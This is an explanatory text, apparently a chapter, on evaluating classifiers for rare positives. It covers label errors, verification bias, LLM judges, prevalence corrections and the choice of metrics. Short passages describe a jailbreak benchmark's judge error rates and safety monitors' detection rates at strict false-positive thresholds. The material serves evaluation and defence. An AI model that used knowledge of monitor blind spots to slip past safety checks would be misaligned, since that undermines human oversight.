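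A panel can make fewer labeling errors than a single expert. If three experts each err on 1% of cases independently, their majority is wrong on only 0.03%, which would reduce the 995 wrong positive labels to about 30. Real panels gain less because several people mislabel the same ambiguous cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers at the image-sharing platform Pinterest with labels from policy specialists. A majority of three reviewers had a false-positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer in one policy area and 1.3 points lower in another. Sensitivity was about three points higher in both.

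Biopsies and long-term follow-up usually give the most reliable labels in medicine, though a biopsy can miss a tumour and follow-up takes years. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* treats recorded cancer diagnoses as correct but incomplete. Labels like these work well when the target is rare. If they miss 10% of positives but never label a negative as positive, a perfect classifier still has a measured sensitivity of 100%, and its measured precision falls only to 90%.

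### When only suspicious cases get the better test

Doctors usually reserve expensive or risky tests for suspicious cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if the result is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so researchers know little about cancers in men with lower results. The resulting error is called verification bias.

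Suppose evaluators give a perfect but expensive test to every case the invented classifier flags and to a random 2% of the unflagged cases. At a base rate of 0.5%, the flagged group contains 450 positives and 4,975 negatives. The unflagged sample contains about 1,892 cases, including one positive on average. If the evaluators analyse only the tested cases, they will measure a sensitivity of 99.8% (450 of 451) and a specificity of about 28%, when the true figures are 90% and 95%. If they instead assume every untested case is negative, they will overestimate sensitivity by at least as much.

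Because the evaluators know what share of the unflagged cases they tested, they can count each tested case 50 times. The single miss then stands for 50, and estimated sensitivity returns to 90%. Begg and Greenes developed a widely used correction on this principle. But this estimate depends on one case. About 37% of such samples would contain no misses, giving an estimate of 100%, and about 26% would contain two or more, giving 82% or less. The paper on PSA testing used simulations to study this problem and concluded that the corrections are inadequate when there are few misses.

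A related bias arises when the unflagged cases get a different test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had angiography, the reference test, and the researchers relied on follow-up for the other 74. A small clot that dissolved without symptoms could count as a miss in the first group but as a correct pass in the second, which would inflate sensitivity. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* points out that the bias can also lower sensitivity. If the second test often gave false positives, some correct passes would be counted as misses.

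Verification bias is common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals. Those studies are decades old, but *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a recent review of tests for thyroid lumps, still found it was the most frequent source of bias. Generally, only surgically removed lumps had a laboratory diagnosis, so AI models trained and tested on them probably look more accurate than they would in ordinary practice.

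### Language models as judges

Many AI developers now get their labels from a judge, a language model instructed to assess each case. A judge is itself a classifier, so someone has to measure its sensitivity and specificity against human labels.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A group of language models served as the judge and labelled 11.08% of responses to the plain requests as unsafe, and 18.65% of those to the jailbreaks.

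The judge passed as safe 16.4% of the responses that humans had labelled hazardous, and flagged 37.9% of those they had labelled safe. The researchers chose this judge because it performed best of several candidates on those same labels, so its error rates on new responses may be higher. The human labels are also uncertain. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses, with a reliability of 0.88 on the final judgement, but only one person labelled each of the other 819.

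These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of hazardous ones should flag at least 37.9% of any large set, but this judge flagged only about half that share of the benchmark's responses under attack. The human-labelled responses came from a different selection of requests, attacks and models, and were probably harder to judge. The judge's error rates on the benchmark's own responses are therefore unknown.

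Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, but argue that the judge was stable enough for relative grading. They divide each model's rate of unsafe responses by that of a fixed reference model. They expect this to cancel part of the error that all models share. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 is graded "Good", and a ratio of 3 or more is graded "Poor".

This argument supports the order of the models better than their grades. If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, a model that gives hazardous responses more often will also be flagged more often. But false alarms add a similar amount to every model's rate, which pushes the ratios towards 1. With the published error rates, the judge would flag 52% of responses from a model that is unsafe 30% of the time, and 40% from a reference model that is unsafe 5% of the time. The true ratio of 6 corresponds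 to a grade of "Poor", but the measured ratio of 1.3 would give a grade of "Good". Even the order can be wrong if the judge errs more often on some models than on others, and Maple and colleagues acknowledge that it may.

False alarms were also the main problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe 21 judges that each look for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or giving false information. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%. The team then made three changes:

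- Most judges now assess a case up to five times and flag it only if every run finds a failure.
- Each judge uses whichever language model suits its task.
- Most of the written instructions now reserve a flag for clear or pervasive failures.

The number of flags fell to 88, of which 43 were correct, so precision rose to 48.9%.

A judge can also reduce false alarms by flagging less, which can make it miss more real failures. To test for this, the team wrote 570 examples of severe failures, 12 to 79 per judge. People reviewed every example and dropped any that seemed borderline. The judges for the most critical failures had to catch all of their examples. The team rejected one version of the student-safety judge because it passed a response that ignored a student's distress. The final versions of all 21 judges caught every example, but the 95% lower bound on sensitivity is only 73.5% for a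 judge with 12 examples, compared with 95.4% for the judge with 79.

The perfect score is partly a result of selection, since the team used the same cases to choose the final versions. It is also weak evidence of how well the judges catch less obvious failures. If a judge flags a borderline failure in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent, it will flag that failure five times in a row only 33% of the time. We also can't tell from the 2,482 test cases how many failures the judges now miss, because the team checked only the flagged ones. The rise in precision is too large to doubt, but its exact size is uncertain because the team checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand, and used the same test cases to tune the judges.

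A judge's error rates can also change without warning. When a supplier upgraded the model behind one MagicSchool judge, the share of responses that passed its factual-accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team traced the drop to the judge rather than the product.

Sometimes a label is wrong because of how a judge's output is handled. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food orders. The agent's automatic quality check failed none of 100 conversations in which people found 23 defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge's notes recorded a suspected bug in 125, but the check never used the judge's notes or scores. Evaluators therefore need to measure the error rates of the whole process that produces the final label.

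### Correcting an estimated rate

If evaluators know a judge's error rates, they can correct its estimate of how common something is, such as how often a chatbot gives unsafe responses. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Write p for the share of cases that the judge flags and π for the true share of positives. As in the denominator of the precision formula,

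p = πSe + (1 − π)(1 − Sp) = (1 − Sp) + π(Se + Sp − 1).

Solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

If the invented classifier is the judge, it flags 5.425% of cases when the true rate is 0.5%. The correction subtracts the 5% false-positive rate and divides the remaining 0.425% by 0.85, which recovers 0.5%.

A small error in the assumed specificity can make this result badly wrong. If the judge's true specificity is 94.5%, it flags about 5.92% of cases. Evaluators who assume 95% will then estimate a rate of 1.09%, more than twice the true rate. If the true specificity is 95.5%, their estimate will be negative.

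Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how uncertainty about the error rates carries over to the corrected estimate. Suppose the judge assesses n cases, and people have labelled m₀ negatives and m₁ positives to measure its error rates. The variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)²Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π²Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

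When π is small, the last term in the brackets is almost zero and the middle term dominates, so evaluators need many labelled negatives. With 500 labelled negatives, the invented judge's estimate of a 0.5% rate has an uncertainty of about ±2.2 percentage points, even if the judge assesses an unlimited number of cases. With 7,300, the uncertainty is still about ±0.6 points. People could estimate the rate to within about 0.16 points without the judge by labelling 7,300 random cases.

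Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected estimate from a judge has lower variance than an estimate from human labels alone. The corrected estimate has the greatest advantage when the true rate is near 50%. At a true rate of 0.5%, their formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 99.5% for both to have any advantage. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough to give the corrected estimate lower variance. One judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

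Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the rate in a random human-labelled sample and uses the judge's output to adjust for how that sample differs from all the cases. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that a refined version gives a poor judge little weight, so the estimate relies mainly on the human labels. With a poor judge, the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies any error. But Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased if positives are more common in the labelled sample than in the cases of interest. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias if the judge's error rates are the same in both. It therefore suits samples enriched with positives, while prediction-powered inference is better when people can label a random sample of the cases of interest.

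Researchers have begun to apply such corrections to language-model judges. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to look for signs of vulnerability in 2,977 British police logs. The model flagged substance misuse in 12.8% of them, but a correction based on human review reduced the estimate to 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 3.7% to 6.5%. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses the Rogan–Gladen formula for many of its results and accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

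*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers to estimate how many pairs are similar. The judge wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the judge matched less than 3.2% of pairs. With only 94 pairs, the true false-positive rate could be from about 1% to 9%. The true share of similar pairs could therefore be a few per cent even when the corrected estimate is zero.

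Each day, Dobi and colleagues estimate the share of Pinterest views that goes to content that breaks a given rule. They normally report the uncorrected rate and apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For the invented judge at a base rate of 0.5%, the false-positive rate is 92% of the measured rate. They also measure their own judge's error rates on a random part of each day's sample, because a convenient set of test cases may be easier or harder to judge than the content users see.

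Comparisons between models are especially risky, because a judge may be better at assessing one model's answers than another's. Fiedler compared two language models on biology questions, where the better model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge was close to guessing on the better model's answers but did better on the other model's, and its raw labels showed the better model 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models increased this false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Prediction-powered inference ranked the models correctly but overestimated the better model's lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends that evaluators measure and report the judge's error rates separately for each model, and make weaker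 claims when those rates differ or the judge is poor.

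## Choosing the metrics

Once evaluators have sound cases and labels, they must choose how to summarise a classifier's errors. Some metrics stay the same when only the base rate changes. Their values on an enriched test set also apply in real use, but users can't tell from them how many flags will be wrong. Other metrics change with the base rate, so they describe real use only if evaluators calculate them at the base rate found there. The table shows the invented classifier's scores on the common metrics.

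| Metric | What it measures | 50% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| AUROC | How often a random positive scores above a random negative | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate | Share of positives found at the threshold that flags 1% of negatives | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are correct | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
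| F1 | Overlap between the flagged cases and the positives | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | Correlation between the flags and the true classes | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| AUPRC | Average precision over all levels of sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Expected calibration error | Average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

AUROC, AUPRC and the sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate depend on the whole range of scores. The table's values for these metrics are based on normally distributed scores with equal spread in both classes. The calibration row uses the two probabilities from the first section, 94.7% and 9.5%, which are correct on the balanced test set.

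### Metrics at a single threshold

As the first section showed, the classifier is 95.0% accurate at a base rate of 0.5%, while never flagging anything would be 99.5% accurate. Accuracy is one minus the expected cost when every error costs one unit, so it suits someone who thinks a miss is no worse than a false alarm and whose test set has the same base rate as real use.

Balanced accuracy gives any classifier that ignores its input a score of 0.5, so one that never flags anything cannot score well. Each class counts for half the score, so the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm changes with the base rate. A miss counts the same as a false alarm at a base rate of 50%, 199 times as much at 0.5% and 1,999 times as much at 0.05%. Few users would choose to weight errors this way. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a competition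 to detect early cancer in the oesophagus, warns that balanced accuracy can overstate a system's usefulness by hiding an unmanageable number of false alarms.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.15 when the base rate drops from 50% to 0.5%, because false alarms then outnumber true flags. It also leaves out correct passes, so it depends on which class the evaluator calls positive, as *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) points out. Treating the harmless cases as positives would raise F1 at the 0.5% base rate from 0.15 to 0.97 without changing any decisions.

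F1 also depends on how the evaluator sets the threshold. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a method for imbalanced data, flags as many cases as there are positives. In a card fraud dataset, for example, it flags the top 0.17% of payments. Misses and false alarms are then equal in number, so F1, precision and sensitivity are all equal.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

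MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 for random guessing, and doesn't depend on which class is called positive. A high value requires high precision, sensitivity and specificity. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) cautions that MCC is harder to interpret than simpler metrics and can become unstable when imbalance is extreme.

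In *Metrics Reloaded*, Maier-Hein and colleagues argue for F1 and MCC with a screening example in which a system finds almost all of the few positives, but only about half its flags are correct. They consider this "quite good, but not perfect". If there are 100 positives among 100,000 cases, and the system finds 98 of them and raises 98 false alarms, its sensitivity is 98% and its specificity 99.9%, which look almost perfect. F1 is 0.66 and MCC is 0.70, which fit their judgment better. But if both kinds of error are equally costly, the system has the same expected cost as never flagging anything, since both policies make 100 errors.

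This last result is correct if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, though they count it as a failure of the metric. The system seems good because most people assume a miss in screening is much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the system's total cost is 298 units, compared with 10,000 for never flagging. F1 and MCC give plausible scores here without anyone stating the costs, but they can't show whether the system is worth using.

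### What AUROC can hide

A ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. This area is the average sensitivity over false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, including many that no user would accept. The part of the curve below a false-positive rate of 1% adds at most 0.01 to the AUROC.

Two more invented classifiers, A and B, show the consequence. Their curves are straight lines between the points in the table and cross at a false-positive rate of about 4%. The costs are per 100,000 cases at each classifier's best threshold, counting each miss as 100 false alarms.

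| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate | 30% | 70% |
| Sensitivity at a 5% false-positive rate | 90% | 80% |
| Sensitivity at a 20% false-positive rate | 98% | 88% |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Cost at a base rate of 0.5% | 9,975 | 14,975 |
| Cost at a base rate of 0.05% | about 4,500 | about 2,500 |

Classifier A has a higher AUROC than classifier B. But if reviewers can handle only about 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 cases, the false-positive rate has to be near 1%. At that rate, with a base rate of 0.5%, A would find 150 of the 500 positives and B would find 350. B's large advantage at false-positive rates below 1% adds only 0.002 to its AUROC, and A more than makes up for that at higher rates.

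Without that limit on reviewers, A costs less at a base rate of 0.5%, and B costs less at 0.05%. A change in the base rate can therefore change which of two classifiers costs less, even when neither one's AUROC changes.

Sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate shows the relevant part of the ROC curve directly. When positives are rare, the number of false alarms is close to the false-positive rate times the number of cases, so evaluators can choose the rate by dividing the number of false alarms reviewers can handle by the number of cases. Maier-Hein and colleagues add that evaluators must use separate data to set a threshold that reaches a target value.

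### The dispute over AUPRC

Many researchers prefer AUPRC to AUROC when positives are rare. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) supports this preference with simulations. At one threshold, a simulated classifier found 500 of 1,000 positives and raised 160 false alarms among 1,000 negatives. With 10,000 negatives, the same point on the ROC curve meant 1,600 false alarms, and precision fell from 76% to 24%. The ROC curve was the same in both cases, but the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity, dropped.

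One test of programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate other genes, used 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but its AUPRC was only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC of 0.772 and a higher AUPRC of 0.106. A biologist who planned to check only the top candidates in the laboratory would learn more from AUPRC.

An AUPRC means little without the base rate, because random scores give an AUPRC equal to the base rate. *CODE-II* (2025), a dataset of heart recordings, gives the example of an AUPRC of 0.60, which is 12 times the random value at a base rate of 5% but only 1.2 times at 50%. These ratios aren't comparable either, since a perfect classifier would score 20 times the random value at 5% and 2 times at 50%.

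Researchers often cite *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) as the source of the preference for AUPRC. Davis and Goadrich wrote that precision-recall curves are more informative when classes are highly imbalanced. They also proved that one classifier's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve does too. AUROC and AUPRC can therefore rank two classifiers differently only if the classifiers' curves cross. *Resolving power* (2023) reports that when the rankings differ, AUPRC favours the classifier that does better at low false-positive rates.

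At a base rate of 0.5%, classifier B has a higher AUPRC than classifier A, at about 0.20 compared with 0.10. On a balanced test set, A has the higher AUPRC, at 0.95 compared with 0.93 for B. Developers who calculate AUPRC on a balanced set may therefore choose a different classifier from those who calculate it at the base rate in use. Calculating AUPRC at the right base rate can still lead to the wrong choice. At 0.5%, B has the higher AUPRC, but A is the better choice for someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms.

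McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity alone is no reason to prefer AUPRC. They write both metrics in the same form. Let t be a threshold set at the score of a randomly chosen positive, FPR(t) the false-positive rate there, and F(t) the share of all cases that score above t. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t),

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of FPR(t) / F(t).

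Apart from the fixed factor 1 − π, the only difference is the division by F(t). Few cases score above a high threshold, so F(t) is small there, and dividing by it gives more weight to false alarms among the top scores.

Suppose a classifier ranks 100 cases and puts the only two positives in 2nd and 50th place. Moving either positive up one place raises AUROC by the same amount, from 0.750 to 0.755. AUPRC, calculated as the average of the precision at each positive, starts at 0.27. It rises to 0.52 if the first positive moves from 2nd to 1st, but hardly changes if the other moves from 50th to 49th. Giving this much weight to the top of the ranking is appropriate if someone will act on only the top few cases, but it makes AUPRC a poor guide if missing the positive in 50th place would be a disaster.

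The same weighting can favour some groups of people over others. McDermott and colleagues prove that if the classifier is calibrated for one group and positives become rare enough in that group, the single correction that most improves AUPRC will almost certainly involve only the other group. They simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose changes that improved either AUPRC or AUROC. Choosing by AUPRC mainly helped the group with the higher base rate, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it made the ranking worse for the other group. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking for both groups.

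These simulations used only 100 or 200 cases per group, so the group with a 1% base rate had about one or two positives. The evidence from four real datasets is weaker. Results were mixed when the groups had similar base rates, but across the eight comparisons, AUPRC favoured the higher-rate group more strongly as the gap in base rates grew.

The researchers also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most commonly cited paper was by Davis and Goadrich, who had recommended the precision-recall curve but not the area under it. The claim persists in *VAE-Inf*, which cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for it.

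A high AUROC can mislead people who are deciding whether to deploy a single model. McDermott and colleagues reply to the complaint that AUROC looks misleadingly high by correctly pointing out that the height of a score doesn't affect which of two models is better, but this only answers the complaint for comparisons between models.

"A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance" recommends AUROC when the use is unknown or misses are especially costly. It recommends AUPRC when false alarms are the main expense and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. The advice on costly misses is only partly convincing. AUROC gives more weight than AUPRC to low-scoring positives, but much of that weight falls at false-positive rates too high for any screening programme to sustain. Evaluators who know the costs of errors or the reviewers'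 capacity don't need either metric. They can compare classifiers on expected cost, or on sensitivity at a false-positive rate the programme can sustain.

### Better on average, worse at a strict threshold

Developers of language-model monitors face this problem when they decide whether a monitor should reason in writing before it answers. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this reasoning on detecting unsafe prompts and responses, using nine safety tests, and on detecting hallucinations, using six datasets. Hallucinations here are answers that the supplied documents don't support.

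The models included general models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1), and versions of Llama-3 trained for each task. Each model classified the cases with and without written reasoning. The score for each case was the probability the model assigned to the positive label, such as "Unsafe".

The results for Qwen2.5-32B on the safety tests, averaged with larger datasets counting for more, show how little the usual metrics revealed.

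| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| AUROC | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| Sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| Sensitivity at a 3% false-positive rate | 44.9% | 54.4% |
| Sensitivity at a 5% false-positive rate | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Sensitivity at a 15% false-positive rate | 78.1% | 78.1% |

With reasoning, the model scores slightly higher on accuracy and AUROC, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it misses a third of the positives it would have found without reasoning. Someone who compared only accuracy or AUROC would not see this loss and would choose reasoning.

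The gap was wider for the version of Llama-3-8B trained for safety classification. Its sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. At a base rate of 0.5%, those sensitivities give precisions of about 17% and 6%. With reasoning and the default threshold of 50%, the model caught 76.9% of positives but flagged 15.3% of safe cases.

Chegini and colleagues trace the loss to overconfidence. Reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, even when the model was wrong. In one example, the model initially gave a safe prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% as it reasoned. Once many negatives have scores near 1, a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes many positives.

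Some of the gain in accuracy came from the default threshold. For the smallest model, Llama-3-1B, reasoning raised accuracy on the safety tests from 54.5% to 65.8% but lowered AUROC from 0.801 to 0.733. The model ranked cases less well, but the default threshold of 50% happened to suit its new scores better. For Llama-3-8B without special training, reasoning lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 77.7%.

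Reasoning can also help at strict thresholds. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B found 70.6% of hallucinations at a 1% false-positive rate with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the model's scores with and without reasoning raised this to 79.2%. The researchers recommend this averaging, which worked well for QwQ-32B on the hallucination tests. For Qwen2.5-32B on the safety tests, however, it gave 33.0%, compared with 36.1% without reasoning.

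They also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. On several safety tests, this score had a true-positive rate of zero at a 1% false-positive rate. This can happen when a model uses only a few round numbers. If it gives the highest one to more than 1% of negatives, any threshold that keeps false positives within 1% flags nothing.

All these models are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the size of the effect may differ in current monitors. Developers can measure it in their own monitors by comparing both modes at the false-positive rate they intend to use.

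### Calibration measures

Expected calibration error groups cases with similar predicted probabilities, compares each group's average prediction with the share of positives in it, and averages the gaps. The invented classifier's error of 0.14 at a base rate of 0.5% is 28 times the base rate. But a low error doesn't make a classifier useful, because one that gave every case a probability of 0.5% would be perfectly calibrated at that base rate and still couldn't distinguish positives from negatives.

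The estimate of calibration error also depends on the number of test cases. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi et al., 2023) notes that even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected calibration error well above zero on a small test set, because chance produces gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. It reflects both calibration and the ability to separate the classes, and lower scores are better. When positives are rare, almost any classifier that predicts low probabilities scores close to zero. At a base rate of 0.5%, predicting 0.5% for every case gives a Brier score of 0.0050, and the invented classifier with corrected probabilities gives 0.0046. Evaluators should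 therefore report the constant prediction's score alongside the classifier's.

Averages over all cases can also hide errors at the probabilities that affect decisions. If users act on any probability above 1%, evaluators need to know whether about 1% of the cases that the classifier scores near 1% are positive.

### How *Metrics Reloaded* reached its recommendations

Maier-Hein and colleagues developed their recommendations through a Delphi process, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, receive feedback on the group's answers and respond again. The process ran from 2020 to 2022 and included five workshops and nine surveys, and the group grew from 30 experts to 73. A core team wrote the surveys but didn't answer them. The group also received 186 responses to a public call for comments, which led it to add recommendations on calibration. Each of the ten parts of the final framework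 needed more than 75% agreement, and all passed easily.

A user first fills in the problem fingerprint, the structured description from the section on costs, then uses the answers to follow a decision tree to a set of metrics. The main branches for classifying whole images are as follows.

| Situation | Recommended metric |
|---|---|
| Some errors are worse than others, and their costs are known | Expected cost |
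| The test set has the same base rate as real use, and the user doesn't want to correct for imbalance | Accuracy |
| The test set has a different base rate | Balanced accuracy or expected cost |
| Precision must be high as well as sensitivity and specificity | MCC |
| The threshold must reach a target, such as 95% sensitivity | Another rate at that target, such as specificity |
| The threshold comes from costs and benefits | Net benefit or expected cost |
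| Every case | AUROC by default, or average precision (an estimate of AUPRC) if the focus is on a rare class |
| Users need reliable probabilities | A calibration metric |

Balanced accuracy solves two of the three problems that the framework's fingerprint separates and people tend to combine. It has a fixed value for guessing and gives the rare class enough weight, but it ignores precision. This is why the framework can recommend it to compensate for imbalance, even though its own screening example shows that false alarms can go unnoticed with metrics of this kind.

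Reinke and colleagues compiled the companion list of mistakes, with 37 sources of error. Several apply to classifiers of any kind:

- A metric may treat all errors alike when some are far worse, such as calling a severe disease mild.
- One patient may supply many more images than the others and dominate the average.
- Software packages may handle tied scores differently, which changes the average precision.
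- A ranking may count the same metric twice under different names, as happened in three of 138 competitions.

In 24% of those competitions, the organisers justified their choice of metrics by common practice.

Maier-Hein and colleagues based their framework on agreement among experts, which is weaker evidence than a test showing that one choice of metrics leads to better decisions. They acknowledge that no method exists for such a test. Two thirds of their experts had a technical background and only 7% had a clinical one, so the framework may reflect developers' concerns more than doctors'. Its main advantage is that users must state the base rate, the costs and the decision before they choose a metric.

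### A minimum set to report

No single metric covers ranking, workload and cost, so an evaluation of a classifier for rare positives should report at least the metrics below. The last column gives the invented classifier's results, assuming a test set of 500 positives and 500 negatives.

| What to report | Invented classifier |
|---|---|
| All four counts at the threshold meant for use, and how evaluators chose it | 450 true flags, 50 misses, 25 false alarms, 475 correct passes |
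| Sensitivity at a false-positive rate that reviewers can handle | 73% at 1% |
| Precision at each stated base rate | 8.3% at 0.5%; 0.9% at 0.05% |
| Expected cost divided by that of the better trivial policy, with the cost ratio | 0.20 at 0.5%; 1.10 at 0.05% (ratio of 100) |
| AUROC, with the full curve | 0.98 |
| Calibration at the base rate in use, if anyone relies on the probabilities | Error of 0.14 at 0.5% before correction |
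| Sensitivity for each dangerous subtype, and the false-positive rate for each group that false alarms would harm | Needs subtype and group labels |

Every rate needs a confidence interval. Evaluators can add F1 or AUPRC for comparison with earlier work if they state the base rate beside it. The counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives matter most, because readers with a different base rate or different costs can use them to recalculate precision and expected cost.

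## Converting results to the base rate in use

The four counts from a test set and the new base rate are enough to predict how often the classifier's flags will be right in use. Godau and colleagues set out a five-step workflow for doing this with medical images, and the steps work for other classifiers too. The table applies them to the invented classifier. A miss again counts as 100 false alarms, costs are per 100,000 cases, and the scores are normally distributed and calibrated on the balanced test set.

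| Step | In use at 0.5% | In use at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the new base rate | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 2. Recompute precision and expected cost | 8.3%; cost 9,975 | 0.9%; cost about 5,498 |
| 3. Adjust the probabilities | A score of 0.90 becomes 0.043 | A score of 0.90 becomes 0.0045 |
| 4. Reset the threshold | Flag original scores above 0.67; cost about 9,930 | Flag original scores above 0.95; cost about 2,300 |
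| 5. Check on local data | Label a sample of real cases | Label a sample of real cases |

The classifier's original threshold is a score of about 0.63, so the fourth step changes very little at a base rate of 0.5%. At 0.05%, it changes the decision about whether to use the classifier. Never flagging anything costs 5,000, and using the classifier with the original threshold costs more than that. With the new threshold, the classifier finds about 33 of the 50 positives, raises about 645 false alarms, and costs less than half as much as never flagging.

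### Estimating the new base rate

Existing records, such as a cancer registry, last year's confirmed frauds or an earlier audit, are the easiest source of a base rate. But they include only the cases that someone detected, and they may describe a different population. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict whether an infection will resist an antibiotic before the laboratory results arrive. At their four American medical centres, 54.3% of samples of one gut bacterium resisted the antibiotic vancomycin, compared with about 30% nationally. For MRSA, a resistant bacterium, the figure was 34% at the four centres and about 43% nationally. A hospital that relied on the national figures would have started from a base rate much too low for the gut bacterium and too high for MRSA.

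A random sample of cases from the new setting, labelled by people, avoids both problems. If the base rate is 0.5%, a sample of 10,000 contains about 50 positives and gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.36% to 0.64%. The invented classifier's precision would then be between 6% and 10%, which is close enough for most planning. At a base rate of 0.05%, the same sample contains only about five positives, so the estimate is poor.

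Evaluators can also estimate the base rate without new labels if they assume that positives and negatives look the same as before. One method uses the share of cases the classifier flags, which with two classes is the Rogan–Gladen correction from the section on reference labels. Lipton and colleagues extend it to any number of classes by solving a set of linear equations, one for each class. Their method works without access to the model's internals, and the classifier doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated. But its pattern of predictions must differ enough from class to class for the equations to have a unique solution, and the labelled data must include every class that occurs in use.

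The other method, from Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker's *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), estimates the new base rate from the scores themselves. It starts with the old base rate as its estimate, corrects every score to that estimate, and takes the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate. It repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate stops changing.

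The researchers tested both methods on artificial data. They trained a neural network on 500 cases of each class, then applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with base rates from 10% to 90%. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| True base rate | Estimate from repeated correction | Estimate from error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
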